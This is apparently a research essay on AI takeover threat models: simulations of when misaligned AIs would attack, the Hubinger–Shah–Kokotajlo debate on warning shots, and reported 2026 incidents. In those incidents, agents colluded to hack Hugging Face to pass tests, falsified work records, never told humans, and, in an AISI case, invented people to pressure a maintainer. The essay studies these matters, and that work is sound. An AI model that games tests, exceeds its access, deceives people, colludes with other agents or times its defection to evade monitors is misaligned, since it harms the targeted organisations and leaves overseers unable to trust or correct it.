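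The simulation's result doesn't depend on whether the AIs share a goal. A thousand AIs that wanted the same thing would still produce an early attack if each acted on its own guess about when to attack. But an AI that knew there were a thousand plotters like itself could infer that the most impatient one was probably badly wrong, and add several years to its guess in case it was that one. An AI that shares a goal with the others has a strong reason to do this, because a premature attack by any of them hurts them all. A selfish AI has much less reason to, since another AI might win while it waits.

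AIs that could talk to each other would do better still, because they could pool their guesses. The average of a thousand independent guesses has a standard deviation of only 2/√1000, or about 0.06 years, so they could time the attack to within a few weeks. Independent mistakes give people an early warning only if the AIs can't communicate.

### When the guesses are wrong in the same way

titotal's thousand plotters make their mistakes independently. AIs that have learned from similar data in similar ways might instead misjudge their chances in the same direction. In that case, the most overconfident AI would be much less of an outlier.

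To see how much this matters, split each plotter's error into a part that they all share and a part of its own. Plotter i's guess is then

Tᵢ = 10 + 2(√ρ · Z + √(1 − ρ) · εᵢ),

where Z is the shared error, εᵢ is the plotter's own error, and ρ is the correlation between any two plotters' guesses. Z and εᵢ are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. Each guess on its own still has an average of ten years and a standard deviation of two. Only the differences between plotters have shrunk.

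On average, the first attack comes at 10 − 2m√(1 − ρ) years, where m is how many standard deviations the most extreme plotter's own error typically lies from the average. m is about 3.24 for a thousand plotters and about 1.54 for ten.

| Correlation between guesses | Average first attack, 10 plotters | Average first attack, 1,000 plotters | Chance that the first attack by 1,000 plotters is premature |
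|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 years | 3.5 years | Almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 7.8 years | 5.4 years | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 9.0 years | 8.0 years | 86% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 years | 9.4 years | 63% |
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 50% |

(The averages for independent guesses are slightly lower than titotal's figures, which are the most common values.)

If the plotters' guesses had a correlation of 0.9, a thousand plotters would behave much like two or three of titotal's independent ones. The first attack would still be premature most of the time, but typically by two years instead of six and a half. If an AI's chance of winning rose steadily from zero to 80% over the ten years, the first attacker's chance would be about 64% instead of 28%. If that attack failed, people would also have less time to respond, because the typical plotter would attack about two years later instead of six and a half.

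At a correlation of 1, all the plotters act at the same moment. Half the time they act too early, and people may survive the attack. The rest of the time they have prepared for long enough and will probably win, and nobody has had any warning. This comes closest to the picture of AIs that stay silent until a single bid for power, but it only requires the AIs to make the same mistakes, not to share a goal or communicate.

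Pooling their guesses wouldn't help them much either, because averaging can't remove an error they all share. At a correlation of 0.9, the average of a thousand guesses still has a standard deviation of 1.9 years. So similarity makes AIs better at acting together without making them much better at choosing the right time.

Nobody has measured how strongly AIs' judgements of their own chances of takeover are correlated. The closest figure comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, which found a correlation of 0.77 between models' forecasting errors. If the judgements of a thousand plotters were that correlated, the first attack would come at about 6.9 years on average and would be premature about 96% of the time. The comparison is loose because those forecasts were about ordinary events, but it suggests that titotal's assumption of complete independence makes the first attack look too early, and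 that nobody should assume a correlation near 1 either.

### Shah's five routes to a warning

The debate about Hubinger's 2020 essay addressed many of the same questions without simulations. Hubinger argued that similar AI systems would all wait and then defect together, so people would probably get no warning that AIs were deceiving them. Shah replied with five ways a warning could still come. He thought similarity would make only one of them less likely, unless AI abilities also increased suddenly.

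| How a warning might come | Hubinger's answer |
|---|---|
| A system too incompetent to count as aligned or misaligned does something bad, and it becomes clear that more capable systems built the same way would deceive people. | He wasn't sure how to think about this, but wouldn't call it a warning shot for deception, because the system isn't really deceptive. |
| A misaligned but incompetent system tries to deceive people, and they catch it. | Less likely, because similar systems would all defect at once or not at all, and a coordinated attempt is harder to bungle. |
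| A competent misaligned system expects its developer to replace it, so it tries a plan that it knows will probably fail. | Less likely, because the replacement would probably be deceptive too and have similar goals. |
| A person convincingly demonstrates that a system is misaligned. | Similarity makes no difference, but this isn't a warning shot if people catch the system before it does any harm. |
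| Another AI system convincingly demonstrates it. | Shah already agreed that similarity makes this less likely. |

Hubinger's answer about replacement is an informal version of the waiting rule. A system that expects a successor with similar goals loses little by letting its developer retire it, and the calculation suggests that even loosely similar goals can be enough. The exception is again a pair of systems that each want reward for themselves, because s is then 0.

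Hubinger is less convincing about bungled attempts. Coordination would prevent a single system from spoiling the plan by acting too early, but the whole group could still be wrong. In the model above, if all the systems make the same mistake about their chances, they attack too early half the time. Hubinger was probably right that similarity reduces the number of bungled attempts, but the one remaining attempt could still go badly.

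Hubinger's other answers are mostly about what counts as a warning. He expected that if a system was too incompetent to hide its deception, developers would notice during training and not release it. Shah counted that as a warning, and Hubinger accepted that on Shah's definition, similarity between AIs would make little difference. Shah put much of his probability on three of the routes: incompetent systems, bungled deception, and demonstrations by people. Hubinger's argument affects only one of these, so someone who shares Shah's definition can accept most of what Hubinger says about similar AIs and still expect plenty of warning.

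### Which skill comes first

Shah thought Hubinger's argument depended on a sudden jump in ability. For there to be no warning, AI systems would collectively have to go from barely being able to deceive anyone to being able to carry out a coordinated betrayal. If they improved gradually, Shah expected people to see some half-competent attempts first.

Kokotajlo disagreed. He distinguished three kinds of competence: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether you can currently take over. He argued that all three could improve smoothly, but if AIs become good at deception and at judging their chances before they become good at takeover, the first attempt will probably succeed, because no AI will try until it is likely to succeed.

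Suppose that AIs become able to deceive people reliably in year 4, to judge their chances of success well in year 6, and to take over in year 10. Failed attempts are likely only until year 6, and people then see no warning signs for four years. If AIs can't judge their chances well until year 12, some may attempt a takeover at any time before year 10 and fail. Every skill improves gradually in both cases, but the order differs.

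Kokotajlo compared this to a mutiny. A suspicious captain may get no warning, because mutineers keep quiet until enough of the crew has turned against him. The mutiny can come suddenly without any sudden change in the crew's skill or loyalty. Shah accepted that the same could be true of attempts to take over the world, but he didn't think this was very relevant, because he had never expected the warning to be a failed takeover. He was thinking of AIs that deceive people about smaller things for a while before someone finds out.

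Kokotajlo replied that smaller deceptions would be risky for an AI, because the victim would try to undo the damage and shut the AI down. Shah answered that, by this reasoning, no human would ever deceive another until he could take over the world, which is obviously false. Kokotajlo thought humans were a special case, because there are many of them, they differ from one another, and none gains power very quickly. He thought the same would probably not be true of AI.

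Much of this disagreement is about what AIs would be like rather than how they would reason. People commit small frauds because a modest sum is worth a lot to them and they will never have a chance to take over the world. An AI that expected to have that chance, and wanted as much as possible, would have more to lose by being caught. If AIs mostly want modest or short-term things, Shah's comparison with humans is a good one.

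The order of the three skills is also uncertain. AIs get plenty of practice at working out what people will believe, since they talk to people all day. They can learn to judge their chances at ordinary tasks, because they find out whether they succeeded. But they can't practise taking over the world, so their judgement of that task may stay poor for a long time. This is a reason to think deception will come early, as Kokotajlo suggests, but the ability to judge a takeover may not. AIs that are good at deceiving people could therefore still attempt a takeover too soon.

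Kokotajlo is right that there could be no warnings even without a sudden jump. But he did not show that the skills will arrive in the order he describes, and he told Shah that he found some kind of warning reasonably plausible.

### The sordid stumble

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave a different reason to expect clumsy failures first. According to the LessWrong entry *Treacherous Turn*, he wrote in 2016 that an AI with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to learn to fake them, because a web of lies soon becomes very complicated. An AI with bad values would therefore probably reveal them before it was skilled enough to hide them. The entry notes that some people call this a "sordid stumble", in contrast to Bostrom's treacherous turn.

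Kokotajlo used the name differently in his debate with Shah, for failed attempts to take over the world that come before any successful one. He said that some people expected these attempts, and that it would be good news if they were right, but he thought they were wrong. Goertzel's scenario requires less, because an AI can reveal bad values by lying about a minor task, without attacking anyone.

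In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) had already questioned the treacherous turn. He accepted that nobody could rule it out in principle, but saw no reason to think it especially likely. He argued that it is misleading to reason about an AI that people design and teach as if it were chosen at random from all possible minds. He also proposed testing the idea on AIs below human level, to find out when they turn on their creators and whether a closer relationship makes this less likely. Barak has similar hopes for research on current models, but they face Greenblatt's objection that the AIs people can catch may differ from the ones they can't.

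Goertzel's claim that faking good values is harder than having them is plausible for a person who has to remember many lies, but less clear for an AI in training. An AI that only wants to appear honest has to get it right when someone is checking, while one that really cares about honesty has to be honest everywhere, including in situations its developers never thought of. If developers check only a small part of an AI's work, appearing honest could well be easier to learn. The argument is stronger if checks are frequent and hard to predict, because the AI then has to keep up the pretence almost everywhere.

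Even if he is right about lying, an AI may have nothing to lie about at first. In a discussion of the treacherous turn and the sordid stumble, a commenter imagined an AI that wants people to smile as much as possible. While it is weak, it sincerely tries to make people happy, because that is the best way to get smiles. It doesn't consider replacing people with something that smiles more, because it has no practical way to do it. It seems kinder than most humans, and people might stop worrying about it. It discovers a better way to get smiles only once it is far more capable than they are.

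Such an AI would have no secret plan for an auditor to find and would make no clumsy attempts to carry one out. Because it is neither scheming nor waiting for its successors, the waiting rule and titotal's simulation don't apply to it until it notices the alternative. By then it might be able to deceive people very well, and it would have an honest record to rely on.

More formal studies of this disagreement have treated it as unresolved. In *Modeling and interpreting expert disagreement about artificial superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy used Bostrom and Goertzel as an example of how two experts can reach different views of the same risk. An analysis in an online discussion suggested that the two men differ mainly about how long an AI would be able to plan against people before it could conceal those plans, and how obvious its bad values would be during that period. If the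 period lasts years, and companies are using the AI widely, the AI is very likely to stumble and reveal its bad values. If it lasts a few days in the middle of a training run, the developers might miss it, or correct the behaviour they saw and unknowingly teach the AI to hide the rest.

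## What AI agents have done together so far

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. In its August technical report, OpenAI called this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. The agents were trying to pass a test rather than seize power, but the incident is unusually detailed evidence of what a large group of agents does when it finds a way to cooperate.

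*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents can go wrong. Agents miscoordinate when they want the same outcome but fail to work together, conflict when they fail to work together because they want different outcomes, and collude when they cooperate but people don't want them to. The Hugging Face attack was mostly collusion, but that doesn't explain why the agents colluded. They might have shared a goal, formed an alliance, or picked up the same bad habit in training.

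### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether an AI can break into a piece of software through one particular weakness. An agent proves success by retrieving a secret piece of text. Some tasks are impossible by accident, because the weakness doesn't lead to the text. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed when they began to communicate. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

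The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, who spent six days at OpenAI. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents in a shared software store. On 8 July, one of them began leaving messages there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the store as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

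Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the secret text for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would check how they got the text and fail them for cheating. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check. METR's understanding is that OpenAI wasn't running it, so the agents could have passed by submitting the text. They could compare notes on the board, but this didn't help much because they had all drawn the same wrong conclusion from the paper.

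About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger computing budget. The founder gave it a file of notes so it could continue the work. The newcomer became a leading organiser and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

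The attack grew out of this work, as agents tried to find records on Hugging Face's systems that would show how the scoring worked. Early on 11 July, one of them got access to some of the company's files, and the share of agents on the board taking part soon rose from about 20% to over 90%. This resembles the cascade of infrastructure failures described earlier, except that these agents also recruited each other. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

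Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why, but thinks something outside the agents' control probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

### What the agents were after

METR used AI to classify the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons.

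| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain login details or computing resources that agents could share | 66 |
| See what they could find | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the software they were meant to break into | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

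About 60 of them seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand the scorer, and about 30 by a wish to find solutions or other agents' work. OpenAI's report emphasizes the search for solutions more. In both accounts, the agents were mostly trying to get a passing score.

The agents generally knew that they were doing something they shouldn't. METR found that they often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and one justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it." This conflicts with Fortune's (2026) earlier suggestion, in July, that the agents may not even have considered their work cheating, though the Hugging Face employee it quoted may well have been right that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

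The interest in login details and computing resources looks more worrying, because an AI planning a takeover would want them too, but so would an agent that had no idea how to pass its test and wanted anything that might help. The leading organiser had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software it was meant to break into, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no connection. An agent that wanted power for its own sake would have had good reason to keep its access. However, the record of this agent ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

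At least 20% of the agents also showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own work, and about 7% falsified small parts of them. When they reasoned about this, they focused on the automated scorer and very rarely discussed hiding anything from people. This is dishonest, but it falls short of scheming to gain power later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the actions misaligned with the goals of the agents' assigned tasks, a more modest claim that fits the evidence well.

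METR found no sign of a larger plan, but it could not examine everything. Its investigation covered events only through 13 July, and on 19 July agents gained control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI attributes the agents' actions to their attempts to solve the tests. METR also did not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

### Whether they had a shared goal

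Each agent had its own task and its own score, so their goals were initially indexical, meaning that each agent's goal was about its own success. But a general way to cheat would help all of them, and one agent passing didn't stop another from passing, so they had a reason to form an alliance.

The agents usually gave away what they discovered, even when doing so had no clear benefit for their own task, and seldom asked for anything in return. A few made explicit trades, such as two agents that agreed to watch over each other's files, but these were a very small part of the activity on the board. METR did not notice agents free-riding, which should have been a problem in an alliance of selfish agents, because each would do best to let the others find a general cheat that helps everyone.

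Some agents went further and risked failing their own task to get information for the group. For example, several tried to crash the software they were meant to break into, to see whether a modified version would replace it. If the experiment failed, they would almost certainly fail the task.

How much this reveals about their goals depends on what they thought they were giving up. Suppose an agent has a chance c of passing its own task, and would lose it by volunteering for an experiment. The experiment would raise the chance of passing by d for each of k other agents. If the agent values another agent's pass s times as much as its own, it should volunteer when

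s·k·d > c.

If the experiment would raise the chances of 100 other agents by one percentage point each, k·d is 1, and the agent should volunteer when s is greater than c. An agent with a 50% chance of passing would have to care more than half as much about another agent's success as about its own, while an agent with a 2% chance would have to care more than a fiftieth as much.

Many volunteers were more like the second agent. Organisers told recruiters to look for agents with little budget left. Other volunteers believed the scorer would fail them anyway because they had already seen the secret text. One of these still had a very large budget and hesitated to end its run early, but concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Agents that cared only slightly about other agents could have made such sacrifices.

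Agents that thought they had more to lose were less generous. The agent that first proposed an experiment on the scorer prepared an ambitious version, then estimated that it might have a greater than 20% chance of ruining the agent's own task and less than a 5% chance of being useful. It deleted the experiment minutes before submitting its work. Another agent promised to take a risk for the group and then tried to delay by two hours. A third agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had no score left to lose and that the information would "save hundreds", and the second agent apparently gave in. If all the agents had cared only about the total number of passes, recruiters might still have had to argue about the odds, but not about who was making the sacrifice.

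The agents' concern for each other therefore affected what they did, but it was limited. They never faced the choice that copies A and B faced in the earlier example, where only one could have the reward. Cooperation among agents that can all pass is weak evidence of what they would do if only one could pass.

### Habits from training

A simpler explanation is that the agents were doing what they had learned to do. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Nearly all the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards. OpenAI trains its leading models to divide up work and exchange information when they have a tool for it. If an agent trained this way finds a board full of requests and assignments, it might treat the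 board as another team to join. Some agents may have taken the assignments as instructions.

Events before July support this explanation. On 12 May, an agent in a training run couldn't reach a file it needed, so it left a note asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Others found the note the next day and began leaving their own. OpenAI later examined one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, had risen sharply. OpenAI believes the habit began with the approved collaboration tool, and that training then reinforced the habit when it helped agents complete tasks.

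OpenAI also created a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the same software and general instructions as customers' agents, including instructions to stay within bounds. A change of instructions should have made less difference to agents strongly committed to a goal of their own, unless they were biding their time. The result fits a bad habit that depends on circumstances much better than it fits a hidden common purpose.

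The incident therefore seems to have come mainly from a flaw the agents shared, which produced something like an alliance because they also had a common interest. That is less alarming than a shared goal, but it was enough to get hundreds of agents to attack a company together. The agents didn't need identical weights to cooperate, since instances of two models took part, though both models came from the same developer and had probably learned similar habits.

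### Refusing and informing

METR describes only one agent that refused outright to take part. It saw that another agent had probably uploaded harmful files to Hugging Face, recognised this as malicious, and decided to keep away. A small fraction of agents on the board kept to their own tasks, and most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never used the board. These agents can't be counted as refusing, because many had tasks they could solve or never discovered there was anything to join.

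Some agents took part in the break-in but objected to some later steps. One avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's servers because it thought the ethical risk was too great, but continued to use stolen login details. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A different agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the agent that had asked obeyed. It is odd for agents to worry about a misleading email during a break-in, but this suggests that they had kept some of the scruples developers try to teach them and applied them very unevenly.

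No agent told a human. METR searched all the transcripts it had, about 1,300, and found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Those agents decided that reporting wasn't their task or saw no easy way to do it. Some agents raised concerns with the board instead, as if it were in charge.

This weakens the case that large conspiracies among AIs would leak, as in the earlier example where each member had a 5% chance of reporting the plot. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had even a 0.25% chance of alerting someone, there would have been a 95% chance of at least one doing so. But the agents were not independent, because nearly all were instances of one model. If that model tends not to report, adding more instances won't help much. A group that included models from several developers might behave differently, as might agents with a clear way to report.

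### How well they worked together

Together, the agents did things that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even if it had run for a very long time. For example, they learned part of the command that started the scorer because some agents left behind programs that would message the board after their own runs had ended. The agents also developed rules for who controlled a shared file and when others could object. When the agent responsible for one file stopped replying, another waited, announced a countdown, and replaced the file after no one objected. The first agent thanked the second when it returned.

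The agents also often failed to coordinate. One announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. Another found that somebody had changed a file it had asked them to leave alone. Several agents seem to have crashed their own runs while testing ways to falsify records, and others spread confident but wrong predictions about when their computers would reset. These failures somewhat support Barnett's view that large groups are hard to organise, even when their members want to help each other.

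On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys that others could use to check their signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. At least one agent trusted a signature without checking it. These signatures are much more modest than the binding commitments that worry Yudkowsky, because a signature can prove who made a promise but not that they will keep it.

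METR's investigators relied partly on instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to search and summarise the records, which were too long for people to read in full. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code in harmless-sounding terms, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. A second Sol agent then said that the first might have overstated the problem, because the attacker had the board's approval.

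This may have happened because a model tends to take on the perspective of whatever it has just read. That is a simpler explanation than one AI protecting another, although Goel and colleagues found that AI graders give higher marks to models like themselves. METR saw no evidence that Sol was lying but could not rule out deliberate deception. It warns that Sol's summaries may have been too charitable or may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

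### Agents that acted separately

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic checked 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of these runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million such runs would produce about 43 break-ins.

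In all six runs, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup made this false. Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and affected the same organisation. In each, the model recognised that the system was real and continued anyway. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real computers. It had noticed early on that this would be wrong if the internet was real, but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's system and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

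Anthropic saw no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and it describes no contact between them. The agents failed separately but for the same reason, since each had the same false information and an instruction to break into something. Anthropic thinks the pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but rightly adds that three incidents are too few to be confident.

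The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much higher rate in its own tests. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, says agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. The table shows these actions by model, alongside the other two cases.

| Test | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
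| AISI: GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| AISI: five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| Anthropic's review | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | Tens of thousands | About 700 | At most about 3.5% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the models by how dangerous they are, because they were counted in different ways. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and counted both failed and successful attempts. Anthropic searched for runs in which Claude had reached the internet and reported the six that led to break-ins to real systems. The last row counts only agents that joined the attack, and would be higher if it included those that cheated in other ways.

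In the most serious AISI case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a project maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically told to.

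AISI concluded that the agent was trying to complete its task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe they couldn't succeed without breaking the rules, as with the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so a badly designed test can't be the whole explanation.

The AISI agents weren't entirely separate either. One left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these. There is no sign that the first agent got anything in return, so this was closer to leaving tools for later agents than to an alliance. Because what one agent left behind could make misbehaviour easier for the next, the nine Mythos 5 runs shouldn't be treated as nine independent decisions to misbehave.

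Most of AISI's cases involved an Anthropic model, so OpenAI's training methods can't be the only source of this kind of cooperation. Anthropic may also have trained its model to work with other agents. Or perhaps any sufficiently persistent agent with a hard task will look for help, and other agents with the same task are an obvious place to find it.

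## What warning signs would show, and the probabilities people give

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test and gave little thought to hiding from people, so their attack is weak evidence about any AI systems that might be staying quiet until they can seize power. How much an incident, or a year without one, should change someone's mind depends on how likely it would be under each view of how AI fails.

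### What each kind of failure would look like

The table shows what to expect from each kind of failure. "Later audits" means retesting an old model with better tools.

| Kind of failure | Small incidents | Failed bids for power | Similarity between incidents | Later audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Common, and early | Scattered, if any of the systems want power | Low, unless the systems share a flaw | More cases of familiar misbehaviour |
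| Correlated, without agreement | Many at once, after a common trigger | Only if the shared flaw includes wanting power | High, even between systems that never communicate | The same flaw in every model with the same training |
| Patient | Few, mostly ways to gain money, access or computing power | Occasional, when a system misjudges its chances or expects its developer to replace it | Similar purposes, perhaps different methods | Rare, well-chosen acts that earlier auditors missed |
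| Treacherous | None, apart from slips | Rare, and possibly none before one succeeds | Too few incidents to compare | A clean record, unless new tools can reveal a model's aims |

A shared goal doesn't have its own row because it could be consistent with any of these patterns. Similar incidents are poor evidence of a shared goal, because a shared flaw can also produce them. What AI systems do when they face a choice like the one facing copies A and B would be better evidence.

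A failed takeover attempt would be alarming, but people might struggle at first to tell whether one system had acted alone too early or an alliance had chosen the wrong moment. Investigators would need to find out whether other systems had known about the plan and not reported it.

### An illustrative update

Suppose someone thinks three possibilities are equally likely: AI systems are misaligned and act independently, they share a goal and wait, or they never attempt a takeover. Suppose also that the chance of a visible, serious incident over the next few years is 90% in the first case, 10% in the second, and zero in the third.

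The chance of a quiet period is then 0.1, 0.9 or 1. Dividing each by their total, 2, gives new probabilities of 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5.

| Possibility | At the start | After a quiet period | After a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and misaligned | 33% | 5% | 90% |
| United and waiting | 33% | 45% | 10% |
| Would never attempt a takeover | 33% | 50% | 0% |

An absence of warning signs makes independent misaligned systems very unlikely, but it hardly helps distinguish systems that are waiting from harmless ones. More time without warning signs helps only slowly. After ten such periods, the probability of united and waiting systems would still be 26% if they had the same 10% chance of exposing themselves in each period. If that chance halved every period because they were getting better at hiding, the probability would stay at about 45% no matter how long the absence of warning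 signs lasted.

An incident raises the probability of independent systems to 90%. It seems much more informative partly because the example leaves out a mixed population, in which some systems misbehave independently and others wait. Suppose the mixed population is a fourth possibility, all four are equally likely, and it also has a 90% chance of producing an incident. After an incident, the independent and mixed populations would each have a probability of 47%. The incident would be strong evidence that some systems misbehave independently, but it would raise the probability that at least some were waiting only from 50% to 53%.

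The original example is also too strict in assuming that AI systems that would never attempt a takeover have zero chance of causing an incident. They can still do serious damage because of bad instructions or a badly designed test, as may well have happened in the attack on Hugging Face. If their chance of causing an incident is 30%, then after an incident there is a 23% probability that the systems are of this kind, and the probability that they are independent misaligned systems is 69% instead of 90%.

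### EleutherAI's model

The example treats the AI population as fixed. In *Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026), EleutherAI instead models how misbehaviour could grow as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. The paper divides this work into cooperative and uncooperative labour. Uncooperative labour is work that a sufficiently mature audit would flag and that tends to make later systems uncooperative too.

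People and cooperative AI systems sometimes produce uncooperative labour by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Uncooperative labour also reproduces itself, for example by influencing the data that developers use to train the next model. People and cooperative AI systems develop methods to detect and fix misbehaviour, while uncooperative systems develop ways to evade those methods.

The table gives EleutherAI's central estimates for today, with some of its notation simplified.

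| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| u | Uncooperative share of AI labour | 5% |
| h | Human labour relative to AI labour | 5 |
| L | Leakage rate | 0.062 |
| r | How well uncooperative labour reproduces itself, relative to cooperative labour | 1 |
| b | Stock of detection methods for misbehaviour that developers have documented but not fixed | 0.44 |
| s | Stock of detection methods for misbehaviour that they have also fixed | 0.56 |
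| e | Stock of evasion, including the difficulty of monitoring complex systems | 1 |
| ρ | Rate at which developers fix known misbehaviour | 1.27 |
| δ | Part of the intercepted work that they discard instead of correcting | 0.7 |
| γ | How quickly new systems replace old ones | 1.75 |
| a | Advantage of evasion over monitoring | 2 |
| m | Rate at which cooperative labour produces monitoring | About 1 |
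| c | Rate at which automation makes monitoring harder | About 1 |

The share of misbehaviour that auditors can observe is o = (b + s)/(b + s + e), or 50% today. The share that fixes intercept is f = s/(b + s + e), or 28%. New uncooperative labour before any fixes is

G = L(1 − u + h) + r·u,

where the first term is leakage and the second is self-reproduction. Total production is

P = 1 − u + h + r·u − δ·f·G.

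The uncooperative share then changes according to

u′ = γ((1 − f)G/P − u).

The share therefore moves towards the fraction of new labour that is uncooperative and gets past the fixes. The other equations are

h′ = −h,

b′ = m(1 − u + h)/P − ρb − b,

s′ = ρb − s,

e′ = c + a·m·u/P − e.

These equations assume that people and AI are equally prone to leakage and equally good at monitoring, as in EleutherAI's central case. The prime marks the rate of change as AI labour grows, not as time passes. One unit is the time AI labour takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Faster AI progress would therefore lead to the same outcome sooner.

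At today's values, leakage adds 0.062 × (0.95 + 5) = 0.369 to G and self-reproduction adds 0.05, for a total of 0.419. About 72% of that total, or 0.302, gets past the fixes. Total production is about 5.92, so about 5% of new labour is uncooperative and the uncooperative share stays roughly level.

As AI labour grows, human labour becomes negligible by comparison, and the uncooperative share eventually settles at about 25%. At that point leakage contributes only 0.062 × 0.75 = 0.047 to G, while self-reproduction contributes 0.25. Because there is more evasion, fixes intercept only about 19% of the misbehaviour. The remaining 81% comes to 0.24, which is a quarter of total production (0.96). Most uncooperative labour in the long run therefore comes from earlier uncooperative labour, whereas nearly all of it today comes from accidents.

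### What the model assumes about hidden misbehaviour

EleutherAI starts from an observed misbehaviour rate of about 2.5%. It bases this partly on monitoring of OpenAI's models in ordinary use, which found deception rates between 1.6% and 4.8%, and partly on tests in which Google DeepMind's models sabotaged 2% to 3% of simulated tasks. EleutherAI assumes that auditors see half of all misbehaviour, so it puts the true rate at 5%. It has no direct evidence for this assumption and considers a share anywhere from 30% to 90% plausible.

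The model also assumes that all of today's misbehaviour reproduces itself. EleutherAI acknowledges that most of it doesn't, but expects this to change as AI systems get more influence over their successors. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduced itself, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5% instead of the headline 25%. David Johnston, the model's main author, has said that he doesn't put much weight on its outputs as predictions because leakage and self-reproduction are poorly understood.

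EleutherAI's model groups all uncooperative behaviour together, so it doesn't distinguish between independent, patient and treacherous failure. The model also doesn't assume that the systems share a goal, although EleutherAI's explainer describes a contest between two teams.

The equations still give uncooperative systems some of the benefits of being a team. They put all evasion into one stock, so a trick that one system discovers helps hide the misbehaviour of the rest. This is realistic if the trick gets into training data or if agents leave each other notes. If each system keeps its tricks to itself, the model would overestimate how well independent systems could hide. The model also leaves out the possibility that uncooperative systems would deliberately attack cooperative ones, which they could do much more effectively together.

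### How often the model ends badly

EleutherAI ran the model many times with different values for the most uncertain quantities. In 35% of runs, the uncooperative share ended below 10%, which EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats as the limit of safety. It ended above 10% in the other 65%, but an AI workforce that misbehaves on 15% of its tasks may never try to take control, so 65% isn't the probability of takeover. The percentages also depend on the ranges EleutherAI chose for the uncertain quantities.

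In the central case, halving the leakage rate would keep the share below 10%. So would roughly tripling monitoring or fixing known problems about six times as fast. Faster fixing alone could not get the share much below 8%, because developers can only fix problems they have observed. When EleutherAI let the rates of leakage and self-reproduction fluctuate, the proportion of worlds that ended well fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on how large and how extreme the fluctuations were.

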